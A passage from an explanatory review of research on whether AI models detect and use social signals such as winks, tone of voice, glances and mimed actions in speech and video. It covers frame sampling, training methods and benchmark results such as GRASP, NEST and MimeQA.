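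Context also helps people recognize irony. In *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements*, Spanish speakers' best cue was a clash between the remark and the situation. Tone of voice and facial expression also led them to the right answer, in less time. But when Scott and colleagues gave their models 15 extra seconds of the show as context, every model did worse. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83.3 to 45.6, perhaps because it could no longer identify which sentence to judge. These were small or fast models from 2025, so current ones may handle context better.

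### Hearing a tone and acting on it

A model can also detect a tone of voice without acting on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one test, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insisted, while crying, that everything was fine. In another, it played a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer with a customer who sounded frightened. In the third, it was recruiting volunteers, and the caller agreed in a mocking voice.

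Each system handled each call five times, making 60 calls in all. In 59 of them, the system acted on the words, ending the call with the crying person, approving the frightened customer's transfer or signing up the mocking volunteer. In the other call, OpenAI's system did not approve the transfer.

Yet when Bartelds and colleagues asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually recognised the tone. A text model given only the transcripts never detected the distress or the fear in 20 attempts at each, so the systems must have been using the voice. When told not to rely on words alone, the systems became much more cautious about the frightened customer, but almost all still hung up on the crying caller.

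The voices were synthetic and the study covers only three situations. Still, five human listeners all heard the intended emotion in every clip, so unconvincing voices don't explain the results. Someone checking only the transcripts of these calls would see polite, sensible conversations and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### When words and expression disagree

People's words and expressions can mismatch for reasons other than sarcasm. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) sorts these mismatches by purpose, to help make virtual humans more realistic. For example, an animated patient who claims to be fine while looking distressed would give trainee therapists better practice than one whose face always matches her words.

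In strengthening, the speaker uses the mismatch to convey the real message. For example, a theatre director with a barely hidden smile tells an actor after a standing ovation that the show "was a complete disaster". In mitigating, the speaker means the words but softens them, like a mother who looks warmly at her son while telling him that his grades must improve. In leaking, the speaker's expression reveals a feeling unintentionally, as when someone says "I'm really happy for you" to a best friend who is moving away. Only the first two are deliberate, so a leak is closer to Ryle's twitch than to his wink, although it can still be informative. How reliably real faces reveal feelings is disputed.

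Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella wrote or generated 18 short scenes, three for each of six kinds of mismatch. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose a facial expression, gaze, head movement and tone for each scene's last line. The table shows how often it chose behaviour that didn't match the words.

| Information given to the model | Scenes with a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Last line only | 4 of 18 |
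| Plus the preceding dialogue | 12 of 18 |
| Plus the setting and the speakers' relationship | 16 of 18 |
| Plus the kind of mismatch wanted | 18 of 18 |

The model received only written descriptions, so it had evidently learned something about when faces contradict words, though it needed context to apply this. But every scene called for a mismatch, so a model that chose one whenever it received a longer prompt would have done as well. To rule this out, the researchers would need scenes in which the speaker means what she says. The model also did poorly on softened criticism, choosing a mismatch in only one of the three scenes until the prompt named it.

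The researchers animated some of these choices and showed people pairs of versions with the same words but different animation. Of 49 viewers, 43 thought a colleague saying "Got it, thanks. Just in time" had a more positive attitude with the matching expression than with the sarcastic one. For the mother's criticism, 46 preferred the warm version to the stern one.

Viewers found it harder to identify the purpose of a mismatch. In a separate study, 57 people watched videos without knowing the situation and rated how well three statements fitted, such as that the speaker was being sarcastic. They rated the intended purpose higher for mismatched videos than for matching ones, but they couldn't reliably tell softening from the other two purposes, and they sometimes confused sarcasm with a leak. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella used one video for each kind of mismatch, and their software couldn't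 reproduce the tones of voice the model had suggested, so better animation might have helped. But Geertz would also expect this result when viewers see an expression without its context.

### How text records a wink

Writers can record these signals. A novelist can write "she said, winking at Ben", and a playwright can put "aside" or "with a sneer" in brackets. Linguists who study conversation use transcripts that mark stressed words and give the length of pauses to a tenth of a second. Bartelds and colleagues even produced the voices in their study from text, by adding tags such as "crying" and "sarcastically" to the script.

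Some speech models make better use of a written note about tone than of the tone itself. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) gave four speech models a transcript, a transcript with a written note of the tone, or a recording. When the task was to tell questions from statements with nearly the same wording, three of the models gained only 30 to 36 percent as much from the recording as from the note. The fourth answered "statement" every time unless it had the note. In most of the tests, the models' internal numbers distinguished the tones well, so the models had detected more about tone than they used in their answers. The comparison is uneven, though, because the note nearly gave the answer, and someone also has to hear the tone before writing such a note.

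In text messages, senders can signal irony themselves by typing a wink. In *Sarcasm and emoticons* (Filik, Țurcan and colleagues, 2015), 144 students rated how ironic messages were from 1 to 8. Adding the winking face ;-) to sincere criticism raised the average from 1.88 to 2.68. It made no significant difference to messages that the surrounding story had already made clearly sarcastic, which scored about 7 with or without it. In an earlier study that Filik and colleagues describe, readers associated the winking face with sarcasm in 85 percent of cases, but a friendly message with a wink did not seem significantly more sarcastic than one without. A typed wink therefore suggests irony but doesn't prove it. In *A strong wink between verbal and emoji-based irony*, Weissman and Tanner (2018) found that people reading sentences that ended in a wink emoji had brain responses like those that ironic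 words produce.

A typed wink differs slightly from a wink across a table. People don't type one involuntarily, as they might twitch an eyelid, so readers can usually assume that the sender meant it. But everyone in a group chat sees it, so it can't exclude the others the way Geertz's winker does.

Written accounts are also selective. A narrator who mentions a wink has decided that it was not a twitch and that it mattered to the story. As with court records and diaries, a model can learn from such passages what winks mean but not how often people wink. If a transcript of a real meeting doesn't mention a wink, reading about other winks can't show whether there was one.

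### Thick description by machine

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) takes the case for text further. Its argument starts from the fact that governments, hospitals and social media companies can only handle information about millions of people in a standard form, usually numbers. Standardising removes the context that meaning depends on, so a music service records which song somebody played but not whether it was for a party or a funeral. Anthropologists and historians can describe this context thickly, but there are far too few of them. Language models can read and write long descriptions in ordinary words, so they could do part of this work on a much larger scale.

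Kommers and colleagues propose that a model devise categories for the material at hand and apply them, and that human experts check a sample. They note that such a system must keep the context, allow for several interpretations, and draw on the people involved as well as outside observers. It must also distinguish what something means to people from how much it matters to them, and keep up as meanings change.

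Kommers and colleagues' best evidence for the wink is research on dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a second message for a particular audience. Like a wink, a dog whistle is a deliberate, coded signal that other listeners aren't meant to notice. They cite studies in which language models used the surrounding text to separate coded uses of a phrase from innocent ones.

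This is a position paper and reports no experiments. It leaves open the question of when models can match human interpreters. It also acknowledges that such a system could impose one culture's interpretations on everybody, or help a government spy on its citizens. The paper aims to make meaning available to institutions, not to show that models understand it.

Geertz's own field notes show that a written account can explain what an action meant, but that the explanation has to come from someone who knows. In one story, set in the Moroccan highlands in 1912, robbers from a rebel tribe took the goods of a Jewish trader named Cohen. With the help of a local sheikh, he negotiated 500 sheep in compensation, as tradition allowed. When he drove them home, French soldiers refused to believe him, jailed him as a spy and took the sheep. A film of his journey would have shown only a man with a flock.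 Geertz knew that the sheep were compensation because somebody told him the story in 1968, and a language model could explain this from his notes because they record what he was told.

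## How a model learns social signals from video

A recording can contain the winks and glances that a transcript omits, but software discards much of it before a model learns anything. Most vision-language models handle video in a similar way. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the usual steps:

1. Software picks still frames from the video, often one or two per second, and discards the rest.
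2. A vision encoder divides each frame into small patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what is in it.
3. A small network called the merger combines each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words.
4. The visual tokens join the text in one long sequence, with a written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames.
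5. The language model processes the whole sequence and predicts the text that comes next.

The Qwen team started with a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model. They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of material such as captioned images. Then they trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion more tokens of text, images and video, with very little video at first.

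A model may learn to predict a caption, a transcript of the speech, or the answer to a question. The loss normally measures only how well it predicts these words, so training improves how it processes the picture only where this helps it predict them. Suppose a clip of Anna winking has the caption "colleagues chatting in a meeting room". Detecting the wink wouldn't help the model predict that caption, so it wouldn't lower the loss. People's habits of leaving things out of captions therefore also limit what a model learns from video. Somebody could write a question about the wink, but only if they noticed it and thought to ask.

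Developers now use models to write fuller captions. The Qwen team used one model to expand the text that came with web images and others to describe videos segment by segment. These captions contain more detail than people usually write, but they will leave out a wink if the captioning model misses it.

### Predicting the video itself

A model can also learn from video without any text. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each clip and trained a model to predict what was missing. They used 22 million images and videos, including more than a million hours of footage. The training procedure minimises this loss:

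loss = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

Here *x* is the clip with parts hidden and *y* is the complete clip. The encoder *E* turns the visible parts into vectors, and the predictor *P* uses these to predict the vectors for the hidden parts. Δ gives the positions of the hidden parts. The target vectors come from *Ē*, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars stand for the total absolute difference between the predicted and target vectors. Training doesn't adjust *Ē* directly, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip the same vector.

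The method works even where nobody could have supplied words. *PriVi* (2025) applies an earlier version of it to video of primates.

This kind of training could teach a model about conduct that captions leave out. Suppose that in many clips, one person at a table takes out a phone and the others soon do the same. Captions will rarely mention it, but a model that has learned the pattern can better predict the hidden parts of such clips. Here, the *r* in the formula for reporting bias becomes the chance that somebody films an act, rather than the chance that somebody writes it down.

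Assran and colleagues tested something similar on recordings of people cooking. They trained a small classifier on top of the finished encoder to predict each person's next action. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time, a 44 percent improvement on the previous best model. The classifier needed labelled examples, but the encoder had learned to represent the video without them.

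The method is less certain to pick up winks. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that it can't predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. That helps it follow a moving object, but a wink is also small, brief and hard to predict, so the model might ignore it too. The clips are also short. The longest ones that Assran and colleagues used had 64 frames, which would cover about a minute even at one frame a second. A model could learn from them what people tend to do next, but not whether somebody kept a promise made last week.

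The video also supplies no words. A model trained this way might represent that one person's eye closes and a friend then smiles, but it would not represent what this is called or whether it was polite. Assran and colleagues therefore connected their encoder to a language model, and the combination did better than any other model of its size on several video question-answering tests. This shows that an encoder can learn a lot without captions, although those tests were mostly about objects and movement. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) later took the method further into robotics, using an improved version of the encoder in a model that jointly predicts future scenes and chooses a robot's actions.

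### What falls between the frames

A brief signal can disappear at the first step of the usual pipeline. If a signal lasts *d* seconds and the software takes *f* evenly spaced frames a second, the chance that at least one frame catches it is:

*P*(caught) = min(1, *d* × *f*)

A signal that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30 percent chance of appearing in video sampled at one frame a second and a 60 percent chance at two frames a second.

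That is about the length of a blink. In *The method for quantified analysis and pattern visualization for eye blinking*, Lee, Seo and Hwang (2025) filmed 80 volunteers at 240 frames a second while they watched television, and the average blink lasted 284.5 milliseconds. Winks may last longer. *What is a blink?* cites research in which voluntary blinks were longer than spontaneous ones, and a wink is voluntary. *Smart Assistive Architecture for the Integration of IoT Devices* describes an interface that lets people click by winking, as long as the eye stays closed for 0.6 seconds. The designers chose that threshold to avoid accidental clicks, after a test in which ten users' ordinary blinks averaged 0.182 seconds, so a wink at a friend could easily be shorter.

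*VideoNet* (2026) gives the recommended rate as one frame a second for GPT and Gemini models and two for Qwen3-VL. Other models receive a fixed number of frames, however long the video is. For example, *MEdit-Bench* (2026) used 32 frames from each video for InternVL3.5, or one every 3.75 seconds in a two-minute clip.

| Sampling | 0.3-second signal caught | 0.6-second signal caught | 0.3-second signal in two frames |
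|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames from two minutes | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 frame a second | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 frames a second | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 frames a second | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even these figures overstate the chance of capturing closed eyes, because a frame may catch an eyelid halfway. *What is a blink?* cites research in which the eyes were fully closed for only about 50 milliseconds of each blink. At two frames a second, the chance of catching that moment is about 10 percent.

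A single frame also doesn't show how a movement unfolds. It may show that only one eye is closed, which rules out an ordinary blink, but not whether the eye closed slowly or fluttered, or whether the friend smiled before or after. Catching a 0.3-second signal in at least three frames every time would require ten frames a second. Lee and colleagues consider even 30 frames a second too few for studying the eyelid's movement in detail.

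Some pipelines lose more detail after sampling. *TimeLens* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, merges every two consecutive frames, so a frame where an eye is closed may share its vectors with one where it is open. In the setup that *TimeLens* describes, each frame of a 110-second video also shrinks to about 320 by 320 pixels. A face that fills an eighth of the frame's width would then be 40 pixels wide, and each eye about eight.

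Sampling more frames requires more computing power and uses up more of the limited number of tokens that a model can process at once. *VideoNet* describes a model trained at four frames a second with a maximum of 64 frames, so it can cover only 16 seconds at that rate. Longer signals are much less likely to be missed at low frame rates. At one frame a second, a four-second smile will appear in four frames.

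### Answering from the wording

A model may also fail to use a signal that its frames contain. If the wording of a question makes one answer likely, the model can choose that answer without using the frames, and training on such questions rewards this shortcut. Relying on the wording is easy because the model's language component has usually learned from far more text than video.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, measured how much six models used the video, the question and the answer options in multiple-choice tests. They treated every frame and word as a player in a cooperative game and calculated its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the credit:

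φᵢ = average over all orders of [*r*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *r*(*S*)]

If the frames and words are added to the model's input one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the model's score for the correct answer when item *i* is added. *S* is everything added before item *i*, and *r* is the score. There are too many orders to try them all, so Pollard and Wray estimated the values from a sample of combinations.

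EgoSchema is a set of questions about first-person videos, meant to require watching the whole video. On these questions, the video accounted for 15 percent of the total effect on one model, LLaVA-Video, while the question accounted for another 15 percent and the answer options for 70 percent. For VideoLLaMA3, a later model, the video's share was 30 percent. These shares don't by themselves show that a model is doing anything wrong, since a good viewer wouldn't necessarily rely equally on all three.

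Removing one kind of input at a time gives clearer evidence. The table shows accuracy on EgoSchema, where guessing would score 20 percent.

| Input removed | LLaVA-Video | VideoLLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 70% |
| Video | 46% | 44% |
| Question | 76% | 64% |
| Answer options | 14% | 22% |

Both models used the video, but without it they still scored more than twice as well as guessing. More surprisingly, LLaVA-Video did no worse without the question, apparently because it could pick the option that best described the video. Its score rose by four points, but this sample had only 50 questions, so that is just two more right answers. Newer models may behave differently.

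Harder tests can make the shortcut of answering without the video less useful. When Pollard and Wray added ten more wrong options to each question, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 40 points instead of 26. On a test with much longer videos, however, adding the options reduced the loss from 20 points to 15. Developers can also remove questions that don't require the picture. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the team discarded problems from one set of illustrated maths problems if a text model could solve them without the illustration.

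### When the question contradicts the film

A question about a video may contain a mistake. For example, someone might ask why Anna looked so serious, though the video shows her winking. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 500 film clips of one to five minutes to test whether models notice such mistakes. One question is about the colour of a woman's dress at the moment when a man faces someone in a maroon shirt. A misleading version replaces "maroon" with "blue". Every question included options for reporting that a visual or audio detail was wrong.

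The table shows how often three of the nine models answered the normal questions correctly and how often they reported the mistakes.

| Model | Normal visual questions | Visual mistakes reported | Normal audio questions | Audio mistakes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 53.8% | 48.6% |

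OmniVinci is typical of the eight open models, seven of which reported at most 16.2 percent of the visual mistakes and 6.6 percent of the audio ones. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini reported many more, but they also rejected many questions that contained no mistake. Changing the prompt, even to warn that the question might be wrong, did not solve the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models usually detect the contradiction but fail to act on it. Simple classifiers trained on the open models' internal numbers could tell misleading visual questions from normal ones with 76.5 to 86 percent accuracy for seven of the eight models. But a classifier that used only the wording of the questions was right 73.4 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the part of the internal numbers that the wording could predict, the classifiers still did a little better than the wording-only one. This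 is modest evidence that models detect visual mistakes, and the evidence for audio is weaker.

They also used the internal signal to make the models more likely to report a mistake. This raised the average of their accuracy on normal and misleading questions by 15 points, but seven of the eight models got more of the normal questions wrong. Much of the improvement came from making the models more likely to reject any question. The results still resemble those of Bartelds and colleagues, whose voice systems could usually recognise that a caller was crying but acted on her words.

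### Matching words to the right person

Scenes with several people add another difficulty, because the model has to work out which person in the picture said which words. *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding video doesn't always help. In a test based on party games, video didn't help Qwen2.5-VL predict which player somebody would mention, and it made another model worse at working out whom a pronoun referred to.

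They looked for the cause in the model's attention weights, which control how much each token affects the processing of another. In ordinary photographs, the weights between the words for an object and the part of the picture that contains it were relatively high. In the game videos, the average weight between a speaker's label and that speaker's part of the picture was about a fifth as large. Low frame rates can't explain the difference, because the comparison used still images.

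When Ouyang and colleagues artificially strengthened the link between each speaker's words and image, accuracy rose by about 3 percent on average. The method needs each speaker's location, which people had marked in the datasets. The improvement suggests that weak links were a small part of the problem.

### How GRASP makes questions from glances and gestures

A larger project, *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tries to teach models to recognize who is looking or pointing at whom. It has 290,000 questions about 46,000 clips, totaling 749 hours, from sources such as television dialogue, conversations and party games. Writing so many questions by hand would have been too expensive, so the researchers automated nearly everything.

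The videos are cut into clips of 45 to 120 seconds and sampled at two frames a second. One program tracks each person through the clip and assigns a numbered label, such as Person 0. Another finds the faces, and a matching procedure pairs each face with a tracked person. A gaze model then estimates where in the frame each person is looking.

The next step turns these points into events. If each of two people looks at the other's face for at least a second, the software records mutual gaze. Other rules cover sudden shifts of gaze, several people looking round at once, and one person looking where another has just looked. For joint attention, in which people look at the same thing, it calculates a score:

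*s* = exp(−3 × median distance)

The distances run from each person's gaze point to the average of all the points, on a scale where the frame is 1 unit wide and 1 unit high. A score of 1 means the gaze points coincide, and a score of at least 0.6 for half a second counts as joint attention. This standard is loose, because two people can meet it with gaze points about a third of the frame apart, so they might be looking at different cups on the same table.

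To find gestures, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the clips with a numbered box around each person and the time in the corner. It had to identify pointing, showing, giving and reaching from hand and arm movements alone, and skip anything shorter than a second. The labels did not include winks or other facial expressions. Gemini then checked its own labels and redid those that scored poorly.

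Finally, the software combined the gaze events and gestures into a timeline, and Gemini wrote questions about it. One question was who Person 0 is making eye contact with just as they start pointing at a card. The correct answers come from the timeline rather than from Gemini's free description of the scene, although Gemini had labeled the gestures in that timeline.

Four people checked about a quarter of the questions in the test set, GRASP-Bench. They judged 74.2 percent of these to be clear and supported by the video, but only 42.9 percent of the ones about the order of people's glances.

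### A reward for naming the right people

Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 52,000 examples that listed the relevant glances and gestures before giving the answer. They then used reinforcement learning on about 238,000 multiple-choice questions. The model wrote eight attempts at each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

The total reward for an attempt has four parts:

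*r* = 1.0 × *r*ₐ + 0.1 × *r*_f + 0.05 × *r*ₛ + 0.2 × *r*_g

The first three are each 1 or 0, for a correct answer (*r*ₐ), the right overall format (*r*_f), and separate notes on gaze or gesture (*r*ₛ). The last part, *r*_g, depends on which people those notes mention:

*r*_g = (1 + *R*) × *P*

Precision, *P*, is the share of the people the model named who took part in the event. Recall, *R*, is the share of the people who took part that the model named. Suppose a scene has four people and the question is about a glance between Persons 0 and 2.

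| People named | *P* | *R* | *r*_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can't do well by listing everyone in the room, because that scores lower than naming one of the right people. Even a perfect list adds only 0.4 to the total, while a correct answer adds 1.

The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes about these people. If Person 0 glanced at Person 2, notes saying that Person 2 glanced at Person 0 would earn the same reward. The question may also already include the people's numbers, so a model could copy them without watching the video. To test for this, Kim and colleagues changed the numbers in the questions and answers so they no longer matched the boxes in the video. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50.4 to 32.6 percent, so it must have been using the video to connect the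 numbers with people.

### What the training improved

The benchmark questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | GRASP-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarded for answers and format only | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with all four rewards | 50.4% |
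| Qwen3.5-9B, with all four rewards | 52.6% |

An eight-billion-parameter model thus performed about as well as Gemini. Rewarding only answers and format produced less than a quarter of the improvement, so the other two rewards seem to matter a great deal. But Kim and colleagues added both at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Some of the gain may come from learning the software's definitions. The 8B model improved from 35.1 to 65.8 percent at classifying gaze events, where it helps to know how the software defines joint attention. It improved less, from 24.3 to 37.1 percent, at identifying whom someone was looking at.

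The scores are also harder to interpret because Gemini labelled the gestures. If it mistook a reach for a point, the benchmark would count that mistake as correct, and models trained on the labels would learn to repeat it. This could favour Gemini, which had the highest score on gestures. But Gemini beat GPT-5.4 by about seven points on both gestures and gaze, and other software labelled the gaze, so its own gesture labels probably don't explain its lead.

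Training on GRASP changed scores on other tests much less. MMSI and Online-MMSI use videos of party games to test whether a model can identify whom a player is addressing or talking about. TVQA+ consists of questions about scenes from a television comedy.

| Test | 8B model before | 8B model after | 9B model before | 9B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP-Bench | 38.3% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 52.6% |
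| MMSI | 59.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| Online-MMSI | 55.9% | 56.0% | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| TVQA+ | 71.9% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

On the other three tests, the trained models gained only 0.1 to 1.7 points overall and did worse on some parts. These tests also include the dialogue, which may be enough to answer many of the questions, so a model might get better at following glances without scoring much higher. Still, the results are little evidence that the models learned to interpret social signals in general.

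## How well models read social behaviour in video

A model can misread a social scene because it mistakes the setting, misses a glance, or detects everything but draws the wrong conclusion. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEST, a test that helps to separate these failures. NEST has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of young children, mostly with their caregivers, and each clip has both easy and hard questions.

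The clips last about 12 seconds and come from homes, laboratories and classrooms in ten countries. Annotators watched them without sound, so the right answers depend on what they could see. Huynh and colleagues chose the clips using software that estimates gaze, so most contain eye contact or two people looking at the same object. Speech and the wording of the questions help models a great deal on many video tests, but much less on NEST. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores by 32 percent on average, while adding a transcript of the speech to the pictures raised them by only about 1 percent.

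### From the setting to a shared glance

Huynh and colleagues tested 17 models. The table compares people with the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the two commercial models, both small, cheap members of their families. Scores are percentages and cover only the clips from public sources, because the rest are private recordings that the researchers did not send to outside companies.

| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 mini |
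|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Setting | 90.6 | 94.9 | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| Main activity | 67.8 | 83.4 | 76.9 | 80.4 |
| What someone is looking at | 88.7 | 91.7 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Whether attention is shared | 93.2 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| What happened at a given moment | 95.3 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Whether someone reacted | 79.3 | 62.4 | 42.5 | 75.2 |
| What caused a reaction | 86.1 | 76.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
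| What an action led to | 94.0 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

Qwen matched or beat people on the first four questions. People's low score for the main activity is probably due more to the question's ambiguity than to errors in what they saw. A toddler who bangs a spoon during lunch is both eating and playing, so two sensible viewers may choose different answers.

Qwen could usually name the object somebody was looking at, but was far worse than people at telling whether two people were attending to the same thing. One reason may be that the answer to the first question is easier to guess. If a child is sitting beside a toy car, the car is a good guess even without checking where she is looking. To recognise shared attention, a viewer has to follow two people's eyes and combine the results.

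Gazelle, a specialised gaze model with only 0.3 billion parameters, scored 64.7 percent on shared attention, slightly more than any of the vision-language models. But it was still almost 30 points below the human score, so attaching a gaze detector to a language model would not be enough to close the gap.

### Brief actions and their consequences

The models also did badly on brief actions. When asked what somebody did at a given moment, the typical model was right about 44 percent of the time if the action lasted less than a second and about 60 percent if it lasted five seconds or more. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this is because short actions appear in fewer of the sampled frames. That can only be part of the explanation, because a five-second action appears in about five frames even at one frame a second, and the models still got many questions about longer actions wrong.

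All 17 models were better at identifying the cause of a reaction than the consequence of an action. Huynh and colleagues argue that this is because a reaction reveals its cause, whereas an action could have many results. If a child reaches for a toy, somebody probably offered it, but a child who is offered a toy might take it, push it away or ignore it.

People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 94.0 percent on consequences and 86.1 percent on causes. The clip shows what the child did, so a viewer who watches closely doesn't need to predict it. Having many plausible responses is a problem mainly for a model that relies on what children usually do. Such reliance is a serious weakness in a model meant to record conduct, since the model would be least reliable when people do something unexpected.

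Models also missed many reactions. To check whether models would invent reactions, Huynh and colleagues included 265 clips without one, such as a clip where a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere. In the clips that did have a reaction, the models detected an average of 54 to 57 percent of those between a child and an adult, but only 39 to 40 percent of those between two children or two adults. The models may be using the presence of an adult and a child as a crude sign that an exchange is taking place.

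Free descriptions were vaguer still. GPT-5 mini mentioned 43.8 percent of the details in the human descriptions, and no other model reached 22 percent. Many models wrote that people were "interacting" or "playing with toys". Fine-tuning the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 485 other clips raised its share from 11 to 23 percent. Before fine-tuning, it described one person showing another something in a bag. Afterwards, it wrote that one of them pointed at a black bag on the floor, and the other reached for it, lifted it and looked inside. The same training did not help the 27-billion-parameter version, which had started at 24 percent.

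### An earlier comparison with people's judgements

An earlier, much broader study at Johns Hopkins University found that models judge places better than social interactions. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second videos. At least ten people had rated each video on features such as the size of the place, the distance between the people, whether they were acting together or communicating, and how pleasant the scene was.

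Most of these models could not answer questions, so the researchers used each model's internal numbers. They used 200 of the videos to fit a formula that predicted people's ratings from these numbers, then tested it on the other 50. Image and video models received the pictures, while language models, including GPT-2 and versions of BERT, received human-written captions.

An image model best predicted the size of the place, the distance between people and whether they were facing each other. A language model best predicted every rating of action, communication or feeling. On average, language models clearly beat both image and video models at predicting whether people were acting together and how emotionally intense the scene was. The average difference for communication was too small to be reliable.

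The caption writers had watched the videos and been told to describe people's "actions and interactions". A caption containing the word "talking" almost answers the question of whether people are communicating, so this result does not mean that a model can judge a social scene better without seeing it. Shuffling the words of the captions made little difference to most ratings, so the language models were mostly using which words appeared and not who did what to whom.

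Garcia and colleagues also predicted the brain activity of four people who had watched the videos in a scanner. Here the language models had no advantage. Video models did best on average in several areas that respond to movement, bodies and social interaction, but even the best models predicted activity in these areas much less well than in areas that recognise objects and places. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) examines one possible reason: people rely on how bodies are positioned in three dimensions, which most vision models do not represent.

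### Actions without props

Models can also recognise an action from its surroundings without following the movement. Mime makes this harder because the usual objects are missing. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called MIME. The researchers recorded the movements of two actors miming 47 kinds of action, such as shooting a basketball or playing the violin. They transferred 86 of these performances to animated characters so they could change the background without changing the movement.

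The table gives the percentage of right answers from people and from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of six models on the plain background.

| Background | Gemini, four options | Gemini, own words | People, four options | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.3 | 19.8 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| Fits the action | 68.6 | 51.2 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| Misleading | 37.2 | 12.8 | 99.2 | 93.4 |

A basketball court behind the character helped the model far more than it helped people, and a living room hurt the model more than it hurt people. All the models were almost perfect at choosing from four options when shown ordinary footage of the same actions, with the real objects and places. High scores on ordinary footage therefore don't show that a model has followed the movement.

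Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe each movement before naming it. About 80 percent of its mistakes came from describing the movement wrongly, and 15 percent from misinterpreting a correct description. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### What the behaviour means

*MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) contains 806 questions about 101 mime videos from YouTube. The questions go beyond naming an action to what the characters feel, want and believe, and models had to answer in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.3 percent correctly and GPT-4o 31.3 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for people.

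Much of the models' difficulty again began with detecting what was in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 28.4 percent of the imagined objects and activities, while people identified 89.8 percent. In one video, a man lifts two imaginary children onto his shoulders and juggles them. Gemini 1.5 Pro at first described him as holding a trapeze, but answered correctly once the question mentioned the children.

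Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on questions about characters' beliefs and motives, answering 54.7 percent correctly. But these questions often describe part of the story, and it answered 32.0 percent correctly without the video. The models also sometimes missed a change of mind. In one video, a mime starts reading a book, loses interest and plays a game, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that he enjoys reading, apparently because it gave too much weight to the start of the scene.

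More recent models do far better on scenes with speech. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about what people feel, what they need and how someone should respond to them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, scored 85.7 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 82.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.1. Five people averaged 84.8 percent on a sample of 300 questions.

Most of the questions are multiple-choice, however, and their wording reveals a lot about the answers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0 percent from the questions alone and 76.5 percent when it also had the video and speech. Hu and colleagues found that the pictures helped the model more than the transcript did. Near-human scores on this test don't show that the newest models have overcome the problems with glances and brief actions that NEST revealed, because Huynh and colleagues tested none of those models.

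The clearest remaining weakness was timing, or deciding whether to step in, wait or stay out. The best model was right on 66.7 percent of these questions and people on 79.4 percent. Models also had to give reasons, which another model compared with the evidence in the video. Across all the models, the evidence contradicted or only weakly supported the reasons for 283 of 569 correct timing answers (49.7 percent), compared with 7.6 percent of other correct single-choice answers.

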